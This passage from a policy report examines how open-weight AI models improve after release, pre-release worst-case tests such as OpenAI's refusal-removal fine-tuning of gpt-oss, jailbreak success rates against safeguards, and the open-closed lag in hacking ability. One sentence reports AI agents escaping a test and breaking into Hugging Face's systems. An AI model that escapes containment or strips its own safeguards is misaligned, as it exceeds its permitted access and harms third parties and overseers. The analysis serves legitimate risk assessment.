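The result therefore depends almost entirely on the discount of 0.6, which Lifland and colleagues call arbitrary. They chose it by weighing a few considerations and checking some combinations by eye. The little direct evidence they found suggests less overlap than the discount assumes. On HotpotQA, the scaffold LATS had a gain of about 400 and ReAct a gain of about 4. If these multiplied fully, using both would give a gain of 1,600, and the measured gain was about 1,800. But combinations that work are more likely to be published, and one benchmark isn't enough to show how five categories interact.

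The next table shows their estimated growth rates for different discounts, along with the totals that follow from the same category gains.

| Discount | Total gain by October 2023 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 1,200 | 4 times |
| 0.45 | about 5,700 | 6 times |
| 0.6 | about 45,000 | 10 times |
| 0.8 | about 2.4 million | 40 times |

The central estimate is growth of about tenfold a year, and a rough check gives a similar figure. In May 2020, few-shot prompting was the only method on the list, with a gain of 26. Growth from 26 to 45,000 in 41 months is about ninefold a year.

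At least one entry also looks wrong. Lifland and colleagues give no weight to a method in which models write their own training data, so the total for the data category should stay at 30, but it rises to 134 at that point and later to 169. With the stated weight, the category would end at 38 and the overall total would be about 19,000. This matters less than the choice of discount, but it shows that the estimates are still rough.

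Lifland and colleagues describe their work as context for future experiments, with a lot of guesswork, and ask readers not to take the growth rate too seriously. They note that the rate is too high because newer enhancements tend to use more computation, and too low because their list must omit many methods. They expect these errors to roughly cancel out, but give no calculation to support this.

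A more serious problem is that researchers tested the 19 methods on many different models, often the newest available. The trend therefore describes the growing stock of methods, and it would apply to an old model only if all those methods worked equally well on it. Lifland and colleagues doubt that they would, and give GPT-2 as an example. GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to train. If each year of enhancements really were equivalent to ten times more training compute, four years of them would have made GPT-2 as capable as GPT-4 without enhancements. Lifland and colleagues consider this practically impossible for competitive programming.

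METR's experiment also suggests a lower rate. By Lifland and colleagues' estimates, GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so a year of enhancements should help about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In METR's best scaffold, changing models added roughly 25 points, while METR's year of work on scaffolds added 8. The comparison is rough because METR used only some of the available methods and the two models differ in more than compute.

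A footnote in Anthropic's 2024 policy gives a lower estimate, which it describes as informal, that post-training enhancements improved the best models threefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Training compute grew 4.2 times a year over the same period, and better algorithms were worth a further 2.8 times. Multiplied together, the three come to about 35 times a year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since replaced the 2024 version.

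MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), use Anthropic's threefold estimate to argue that the best models improve as if training compute were growing more than 30 times a year, but they offer no new evidence for the estimate. They also warn that compute and better methods complement each other, so it isn't safe to extrapolate from large gains in only one of them. The warning applies to a released model, because its pretraining stays fixed while everything else improves.

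After three years, threefold growth a year gives a 27-fold gain, while tenfold growth gives a 1,000-fold gain. Neither rate seems reliable enough to apply to a particular model. Progress on fixed weights has also been uneven. METR's year of work on GPT-4 produced little improvement, but a few months of reasoning training on DeepSeek-V3 produced a great deal. An average rate could therefore be roughly right over five years and still badly wrong for the first year after a release.

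### How scale and absorption affect old models

People may use the history of small models to predict how much a large one will improve. If larger models gain more from the same training, that prediction will be too low and the large model will look safer than it is. Tan and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning on mathematics can be used to estimate the difference. If developers later used a thousand times as much compute for this training, the failure rate would fall by about 28% for a model with 7 billion parameters and about 54% for one with 72 billion. Extrapolating that far is uncertain, but the result suggests allowing for more improvement in the larger model.

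The same pattern can limit how much small models that are already public improve. Researchers develop most new methods on current models, and Lifland and colleagues expect them to focus increasingly on enhancements that help bigger models more. Some of these may do little for an old, small model, which might never succeed at the tasks used for reinforcement learning or might lose track of a long plan in a scaffold. Training it on examples from a newer model can overcome some of these obstacles, though probably not all.

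Absorption doesn't by itself improve old models, because training a new model doesn't change their weights. Users of last year's model still need the prompt or scaffold, which helps them as much as before.

New models could indirectly help or hinder the improvement of old ones. Once new models no longer need a technique, fewer people will work on improving it, so owners of old models may be left with the existing version. But a new model that has learned the technique can generate training examples that demonstrate it, and an old model trained on them may no longer need the prompt or scaffold either.

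## Testing a model before release for what it could become

If old weights can keep improving, a developer deciding whether to publish a model needs some idea of what people will later get it to do. Ordinary capability tests give only a lower bound on what the weights can do. A model that passes a test can do the task at least sometimes, but one that fails might still succeed with a different prompt, other tools or more attempts. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

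### Why the bound can be loose

Tests can understate what a model can do, partly because their methods are weak. Starace cites a comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot. Small shortcomings can also compound. *Frontier Lag* gives the example of a test that falls slightly short in nine respects, such as its prompt, tools and reasoning settings. If the test captures 95% of the attainable performance in each and the losses multiply, it shows only 63% of what the model can do. At 90% each, it shows 39%. In practice, the losses interact and can partly offset one another, so these figures are only illustrative.

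Testers may also make too few attempts. Suppose a model completes a task 1% of the time. If testers make 30 attempts, there is about a 75% chance that all of them fail, and the testers will then probably report that the model can't do the task. Someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

Developers can reduce both problems with more effort today, but they can't find out what methods not yet invented will add. The closest they can get is to train the model further before release, using the best methods they have, and test the result.

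### Lost refusals and added ability

Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal scores zero on a test, just as a wrong answer does, so a low score can mean that the model refused or that it didn't know the answer. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, and the score may then jump even though the model has learned nothing new.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, found that across Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, the difference in dangerous capability between safeguarded and modified models widened with size. This sounds like an enhancement whose gain grows with scale, but it follows largely from how the team measured dangerous capability:

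dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of relevant knowledge, and compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers. Removing the safeguards greatly increased compliance but hardly changed accuracy. On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, with or without safeguards.

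Suppose the modification raises compliance from 5% to 95% at both sizes. The measure rises by 0.90 × 0.55, or 0.50, for the small model and by 0.90 × 0.85, or 0.77, for the large one. The increase is about 1.5 times as large for the large model, although the modification added no ability to either. The measure would rise by 0.23 even for a model that guessed among the four options.

With one exception, the safeguarded Llama models all scored below 0.05, so someone who tested only those versions before release would have seen almost no difference between a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 405 billion. The larger model had learned far more during pretraining, but its refusals kept this from showing in the scores. Removing refusals can also make a model less capable. One of the team's two methods lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 points, while the other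 barely affected it.

A developer should assume that people will remove an open-weight model's refusals soon after release. The developer can measure the effect of this in advance, because removing refusals only gives users access to what the model can already do. The ability that people add through further training is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much training they do and how good their methods are.

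### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained a near-final version of the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

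The team used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to train the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without harming general ability. The team then trained one version on biology with access to a web browser, and another on hacking competition problems with access to a command line and a browser.

It compared the results with those of o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

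The table shows the biology scores in percent, from Papernotes' summary of the study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The expert figures come from the study itself and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and are not all calculated in the same way. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that rarely appears in print.

| Model | Long answers on biological threats | Tacit knowledge | Errors in published lab protocols | Errors in unpublished lab protocols |
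|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, with browser | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, with biology training | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| Best of the three open rivals | 76.8 | 74.6 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browser | 72.0 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Experts | about 20 | 80 | 54 | 36.4 |

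The largest improvement was on long answers, and most of it came from removing refusals, which raised the score from zero to 62.5. The browser and biology training together added another 9 points. On tacit knowledge, the browser added 8.4 points and the biology training only 0.3. The team had created extra training data for finding errors in lab protocols, the model's weakest area relative to experts, but the whole procedure added less than 3 points on either protocol test. The test of published protocols has only 108 questions, so a change that small could be noise.

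The fully trained model scored lower than o3 on all four tests. The study's text puts it one point ahead on tacit knowledge, but o3 is ahead in both the listed scores and OpenAI's model card. In separate tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the trained model performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The cybersecurity training helped even less. On professional-level competition problems, the trained model scored 3 points below o3, and its improvement over the original model was within the margin of error. None of the models completed a simulated attack on a computer network unaided. Wallace and colleagues also tried training the model on a stronger model's successful solutions and having it choose among several actions at each step, but neither method added more than 4 points.

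They estimated how far repeated attempts could take an attacker with the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and k is the number of attempts. If attempts succeed or fail independently, α is 1. If the model tends to fail for the same reason each time, α is lower and retries help less. With α at 0.5, for example, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. The fitted curve implies that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

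The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance it. In the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Wallace and colleagues (2026) call the net new harm from the release "limited". They based this partly on a comparison with models that were already public, which is different from arguing that gpt-oss is safe in itself. The comparison understates what those models can do, because the team didn't train them further and mostly tested them without a browser.

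OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted 9. Of the six most urgent, METR considered five implemented and one, a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High risk, partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell how much room the result leaves for later improvement.

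The review was narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. It also didn't ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed, or a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively for legitimate reasons and then published the new weights. The start-up case seems at least as likely as a well-funded criminal project. Zhang recommends that developers specify the attacker before testing, including the attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Time matters most here, because an attacker willing to wait can use methods that arrive years after the release.

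### What Thinking Machines tested before releasing Inkling

The American company Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's own tests of whether the models had dangerous knowledge and could use it, and of broader misuse and harmful requests involving text, images and sound. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release. FAR.AI tested for cybersecurity risks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users.

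The company also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and reran its tests of dangerous skills. These versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models and gave no new help on the dangerous tasks. The outside testers also found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond what open models already allowed. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk and noted that neither model was at the frontier.

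This is useful evidence about lost refusals but weak evidence about added ability. As the company describes it, the training aimed only to make the models comply. That matches the second row of the gpt-oss table and leaves out the specialist training in the fourth row. The omission may not matter much for biology, where specialist training added only a few points to gpt-oss's scores, but it could matter more for agent tasks. For example, a test that only removed refusals would have missed the gains that Wu and colleagues got from narrow training in travel planning. Thinking Machines also gives no scores, so readers can't judge how close the modified models came to a dangerous level.

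In its plan for future models, the company suggests letting outsiders fine-tune a model on its computers before it publishes the weights. This could provide better evidence, because many users would try to improve the model for their own purposes, and the company could see how far they got while it could still withdraw access.

### Whether such tests bound future capability

It is reasonable to treat a result like OpenAI's as a rough ceiling, at least for a while. OpenAI's training methods were probably better than those of nearly any attacker at the time, and some of the specialist data would be hard for a novice to assemble. The model had also been through extensive reinforcement learning, so the easy gains may already have been made. METR's small gains from a year of scaffold work on GPT-4 fit this explanation. In cybersecurity, several quite different methods all failed to help much,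 which is stronger evidence than the failure of one method.

A score that stops rising shows only that one kind of training has stopped working. In Clay and colleagues' quotation experiment, for instance, reinforcement learning did not improve Qwen3-8B until the team had fine-tuned it.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the poor cybersecurity results mostly to the model's general weaknesses as an agent. It managed its time badly, made mistakes with tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Developers are working hard to fix these problems for commercial reasons, so the results are less reassuring than they look. Z.ai's update of GLM-5 for long agent tasks, for example, also made the model much better at a hacking benchmark. A similar update to gpt-oss by a company with no interest in hacking could make the original estimate obsolete.

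The test also left out some known methods. The team acknowledges that its training data was fairly small, its scaffolds were simple, and it had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Before pretraining gpt-oss, OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous biology and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. The team suspects that restoring this material would not bring quick gains, because gpt-oss performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such cut. But it didn't try this, and it lists more pretraining as a way an attacker might do better. Cursor's success with continued pretraining on Kimi K2.5 is a reason to test the effect of more pretraining directly.

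A budget in the millions also doesn't cover everything outsiders have already done with other models. OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Later training with three times the compute of the base model, as in Cursor's case, would cost over $12 million. A large company or a state could easily afford this.

The study seems to give a reasonable estimate of the most that a capable attacker could have got from gpt-oss in the months after its release, using methods known in mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about what the same weights could do after three years, especially since nobody has a reliable figure for how fast capabilities improve after release. OpenAI's model card describes the cybersecurity results as likely lower bounds, because better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially.

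Training tests are still much better than testing only the version that the developer plans to publish. They would be more informative if developers published the scores over the course of training, the compute used and the score they consider dangerous. Developers can allow less for later progress if a model's score is flat under several training methods and far below the dangerous level than if it was still rising when the budget ran out. Developers should also test the largest model they intend to release, as OpenAI did, since larger models have usually gained more from the same training.

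Researchers can check these estimates against models that have already been released. The gpt-oss weights are public, so researchers could repeat the biology and cybersecurity training with the methods of late 2026 and compare the results with OpenAI's. A large difference would show how much the original test should have allowed for improvements in training methods, and a small one would be the best evidence yet that such tests remain accurate over time.

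### When to test again

Published evaluations are a poor substitute for new tests, partly because they describe older or weaker models. In *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor compared the models in 12,668 academic papers from January 2022 to April 2026 with the best public model at the time of each test. On Epoch AI's general capability index, the median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

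The true gap may be smaller, because most of the test dates are estimates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a known index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may also have been done more carefully than most, so neither figure clearly represents the whole literature. The audit doesn't cover the tests that developers run before a release. The index gap reflects which model researchers chose, so it doesn't show how well they elicited it.

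The audit's findings on reporting are more relevant to elicitation. Only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a low score came from the model or the set-up, and can't repeat the test properly when a better method appears. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A regulator who relied on these papers would probably underestimate what outsiders could do with a released model.

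The best reason to repeat a release test is that a new method has substantially improved a similar model, as reasoning training did in 2024. Other reasons are a much stronger model that could serve as a teacher, or a new scaffold or tool for the dangerous task. If someone publishes an improved version of the same base model, testers can test that version, which takes less work than reproducing the training. Testers should retest sooner if the model scored close to the dangerous level, because a small gain could take it past that level.

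Some improvements stay secret, so it makes sense to retest a model at regular intervals even when nothing obvious has changed. How often to retest, and whether the law should require it, depends on the safety margin the developer left at release. Tests can also become outdated before release. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still evaluating gpt-oss, and OpenAI had to add them to its comparison.

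Once a model's weights are open, a worrying retest result comes too late to stop the release. The result can still be useful for warning people who defend computer systems or screen orders for biological materials, and for improving the developer's estimate for its next model.

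## Permanent release and the comparison with other available models

If a retest of a hosted model reveals a fault, the developer can still replace the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. If testers found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could not recall the copies already downloaded.

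### What a developer can still do after release

If somebody discovers a scaffold that makes a hosted model much better at hacking, the developer can look for customers who are using it, close their accounts, add a filter that blocks such requests, or limit the model to customers with verified identities. If all of that fails, it can withdraw the model. These measures are far from perfect. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a developer can patch a hosted model after such a discovery, for every customer at once.

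The developer of an open-weight model has weaker options. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists two in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. The developer can stop offering the download, which slows the spread, or publish a safer replacement and hope people switch. Neither affects copies people already have. Users can also delete any filter that came with the model, and Casper and colleagues say people have already fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable their safeguards.

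After a theft, the developer still controls its own service but not the thief's copy. Withdrawing the hosted model would take it away from customers but not from the thief. The developer also can't see how the thief improves the model, and may not know about the theft.

Some precautions work only before release. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. AISI and its research partners found that filtering harmful material out of the training data could be more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. It is less clear that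 filtering works for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

The same post-release gain therefore carries a different risk for a hosted model than for one with public weights. A new scaffold might raise a model's success rate on a dangerous task from 10% to 30%. If the model is hosted and the developer takes three weeks to notice and block the problem, attackers have the extra ability for three weeks. If the weights are public, the scaffold gives attackers an advantage until they can get another model that is at least as capable and equally free of restrictions. If that takes six months, the advantage lasts almost nine times as long.

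### The marginal-risk objection

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both compared their open-weight models with ones that were already public. A developer could extend the same reasoning to improvements that come later:

1. Improving an old model takes time.
2. In the meantime, other developers release better models.
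3. People who want to do harm can use those better models.
4. They would choose the better models, so the improved old one lets them do little that they couldn't do anyway.

If all of this is true, a release that adds little risk today will also add little later. Post-release gains can be large, as long as the rest of the field improves faster.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Cybersecurity offers good evidence that better models keep arriving. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developers keep private. One test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest suited a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest required an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts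 per task.

The other main test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model usually made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Two later measurements use different tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported results on three new simulated networks.

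| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Epoch AI's index | best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
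| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | three new networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | about 4.5 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, but put GLM-5.2's overall ability at the level of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

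Open models' lag behind closed ones is less certain for long attacks than for short tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for hacking. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so their true lag may be a little shorter.

A few months can still make a large difference to what a model can do. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports July tests of an earlier Moonshot model. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks that required turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best US models did so in an average of 20.

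The closed models have also kept improving. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed on the hardest of the new networks, which has no planted route for an attacker. But Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten it. Someone who improves an open model after its release usually starts several months behind the best closed models, which will probably have advanced again by the time the work is finished.

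### Whether attackers can use the better models

The objection is weaker on access. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology tasks and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it. The refusals leave the hacking comparison with Opus 4.7 incomplete, but they also show the difference in access, since a criminal who asked Opus 4.7 for the same help would mostly have been refused.

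Lag measurements can hide differences in safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do, but ordinary customers have to use those models with the safeguards on. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. AISI, which has no such interest, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of its tasks, even though Moonshot had cut hacking data.

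Image generators also suggest that people who want to cause harm don't always move to the best model. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Price can matter too. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone who wanted to attack a thousand poorly protected targets might well choose the cheaper model, even if both were available.

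If safeguards prevent someone from using the closed models, the relevant comparison is with other open models. This comparison supports the objection more than one might expect. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026, and Moonshot planned to release the weights of the stronger Kimi K3 by late July. On ExploitBench, the Chrome test described above, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Kimi K3 scored 32%, with partial credit for intermediate steps. GLM-5.2 was therefore the leading open model for about six weeks, and a modest improvement to it would soon have made little difference.

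But the next model to take the lead, GLM-5.3, was an improved GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai made it solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. In Z.ai's own tests, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in about two months. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws and hadn't intended such a large improvement at exploiting them. Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website similarly describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training.

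In these cases the improved old model and the better new one were built on the same base model, though the objection treats them as rivals. Anyone who judged GLM-5.2 by its June score would have badly underestimated what its weights could support by August. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.3 without publishing GLM-5.2, so the June release didn't cause this gain. But it let every other well-funded group attempt something similar, as Cursor had done with Kimi K2.5.

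### Lost preparation time

The timing of a better open model matters even if its arrival is certain. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, according to Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3 made similarly strong abilities available to anyone. If improvements to an older open model had made them available after two months, defenders would have had about three fewer months to work.

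Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that this head start mattered so much. He had argued that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, which people called Black October, then followed. Lambert still largely defends his argument, but is "nervous about it" and concedes that "fine" may not be the right word for what is coming.

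The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence about the risk in April, because defenders had spent the months in between repairing software with a model of similar strength. Lambert's stronger point is that a flaw is only one part of an attack. In one experiment with Firefox, for example, the attacker would also have had to get people to visit a malicious website.

That experiment shows why defenders need time as well as better models. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser, using about $1,000 of computing. A defender with a stronger model may find a flaw first and still fail to protect users in time, because a weaker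 model can learn about the flaw from the published fix. Mozilla could deliver its fixes faster, but changing how a company ships software takes time.

### Harms that depend on a fixed level of ability

Some attacks require only a certain level of ability, and the existence of a stronger model doesn't change that level. One of the simulated December networks represents a small company with basic protections such as antivirus software. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on this network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. GPT-6 Astra's success against a much better protected network doesn't make the small company any safer. Real networks may be harder to attack, since no defenders responded in the simulations and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

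Suppose an old open model improves from 5% to 50% on such an attack. The change matters much more if every other model with that ability is hosted and monitored than if another open model already succeeds half the time. The first unrestricted model to reach a dangerous level therefore adds the most risk, and an old model can become the first through gains made after its release.

In cybersecurity, defenders can fix flaws so that attackers need more capable AI. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos doubts that defenders can keep up, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. By contrast, producing a known pathogen requires much the same steps however good AI becomes, so an old model with dangerous biology capabilities might remain dangerous for longer.

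### Many small additions

The objection rests on comparing each release with the models already public, but each release then becomes part of the comparison for the next one. Suppose the best public model completes a dangerous task 2% of the time, and developers publish a new model only if it scores at most 3 percentage points higher. After each release, outsiders improve the new model by another 2 points.

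| Release | Best public model beforehand | New model when tested | Addition shown by the test | New model after later improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 3 points | 7% |
| 2 | 7% | 10% | 3 points | 12% |
| 5 | 22% | 25% | 3 points | 27% |
| 10 | 47% | 50% | 3 points | 52% |

Every release passes, yet after ten releases the success rate has risen from 2% to 52%. The tests measured 30 of those 50 points as gains. No test measured the other 20, which came from improvements after release and were already part of the baseline by the next test. Compared with the models that were public at the start, the tenth release adds 48 points.

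The steps in this example are invented, and real ones can be larger. On ExploitBench, the best open score rose by 8 points with Kimi K3 and then by 22 with GLM-5.3, all within about two months.

If one developer refused to publish the fifth model, another might publish a similar one a month later, so the refusal wouldn't necessarily stop the sequence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard for open releases, so one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous. The marginal-risk objection is therefore more convincing for a single developer than for a regulator, whose decision can apply to the whole sequence.

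### What open weights make possible

Open release also has benefits that hosted access can't fully replace. An organisation can adapt the model to a particular task and run it on its own computers without sending private data to the provider. The permanence that makes open release risky also helps users, because the provider can't change or withdraw a model they depend on, and researchers can repeat an experiment on the same weights years later.

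Some safety research, including part of AISI's work on what happens inside models, requires access to the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1's release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about an open model by probing and modifying it in ways a hosted service would rarely permit.

The economic evidence is less direct. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy and that open-source software could eventually contribute about 2.2% of global GDP. Neither figure measures open-weight AI, and they found few studies specific to it.

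Open models also help defenders. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more, but Papadatos considers this overstated. One incident can't settle that disagreement, but open models do reach defenders whom a restricted programme such as Anthropic's leaves out.

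Post-release gains also increase these benefits. The training that made GLM-5.3 better at attacking software also made it better at ordinary programming and at finding flaws for defenders to fix. A small company or university with the old weights can use a new scaffold without paying for a new model. Safety researchers can apply new methods to a model they have studied for years. A forecast that a model will improve after release is therefore not enough reason by itself to keep it closed. The decision depends largely on which abilities are likely to improve and whether defenders can use them quickly enough.

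A developer that starts with hosted access can publish the weights later, but it can't withdraw them once they are published. Waiting delays the benefits, and it may prevent little harm if a similar open model appears in the meantime. Waiting is most valuable when the developer is unsure how much further the model will improve. Z.ai's two-week delay gave its partners time to test GLM-5.3 as it was, but GLM-5.2's exploit score had taken about two months to double, so a two-week wait would probably miss a similar gain.

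## Safety margins and rules that allow for later improvement

A developer that can't wait to see how a model improves has to leave room for that improvement. It does this with a safety margin, which is the gap between the model's tested capability and the level judged dangerous. The margin has to cover the gain expected during the period of exposure, the time when people can use the model. It also has to allow for error, because the test may have missed some of the model's present ability and the forecast may be too low.

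### Calculating the margin

If enhancements are worth a factor of g a year in training compute, and the exposure lasts T years, then

margin = g^T × allowance for error

A margin of 9 means treating a model as dangerous if an otherwise similar model trained with nine times as much compute would be. Over two years, growth of threefold a year, roughly the rate from Anthropic, requires a margin of 9. Growth of tenfold a year, roughly the rate from Lifland and colleagues, requires a margin of 100. An allowance of 3 for error would raise these margins to 27 and 300, because compute-equivalent gains multiply.

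The result depends heavily on the period, as the table shows before any allowance for error.

| Situation | Period of exposure | Margin at threefold a year | Margin at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, retested every six months | 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Hosted model, retired without a retest | 2 years | 9 | 100 |
| Public weights, counted for five years | 5 years | 243 | 100,000 |

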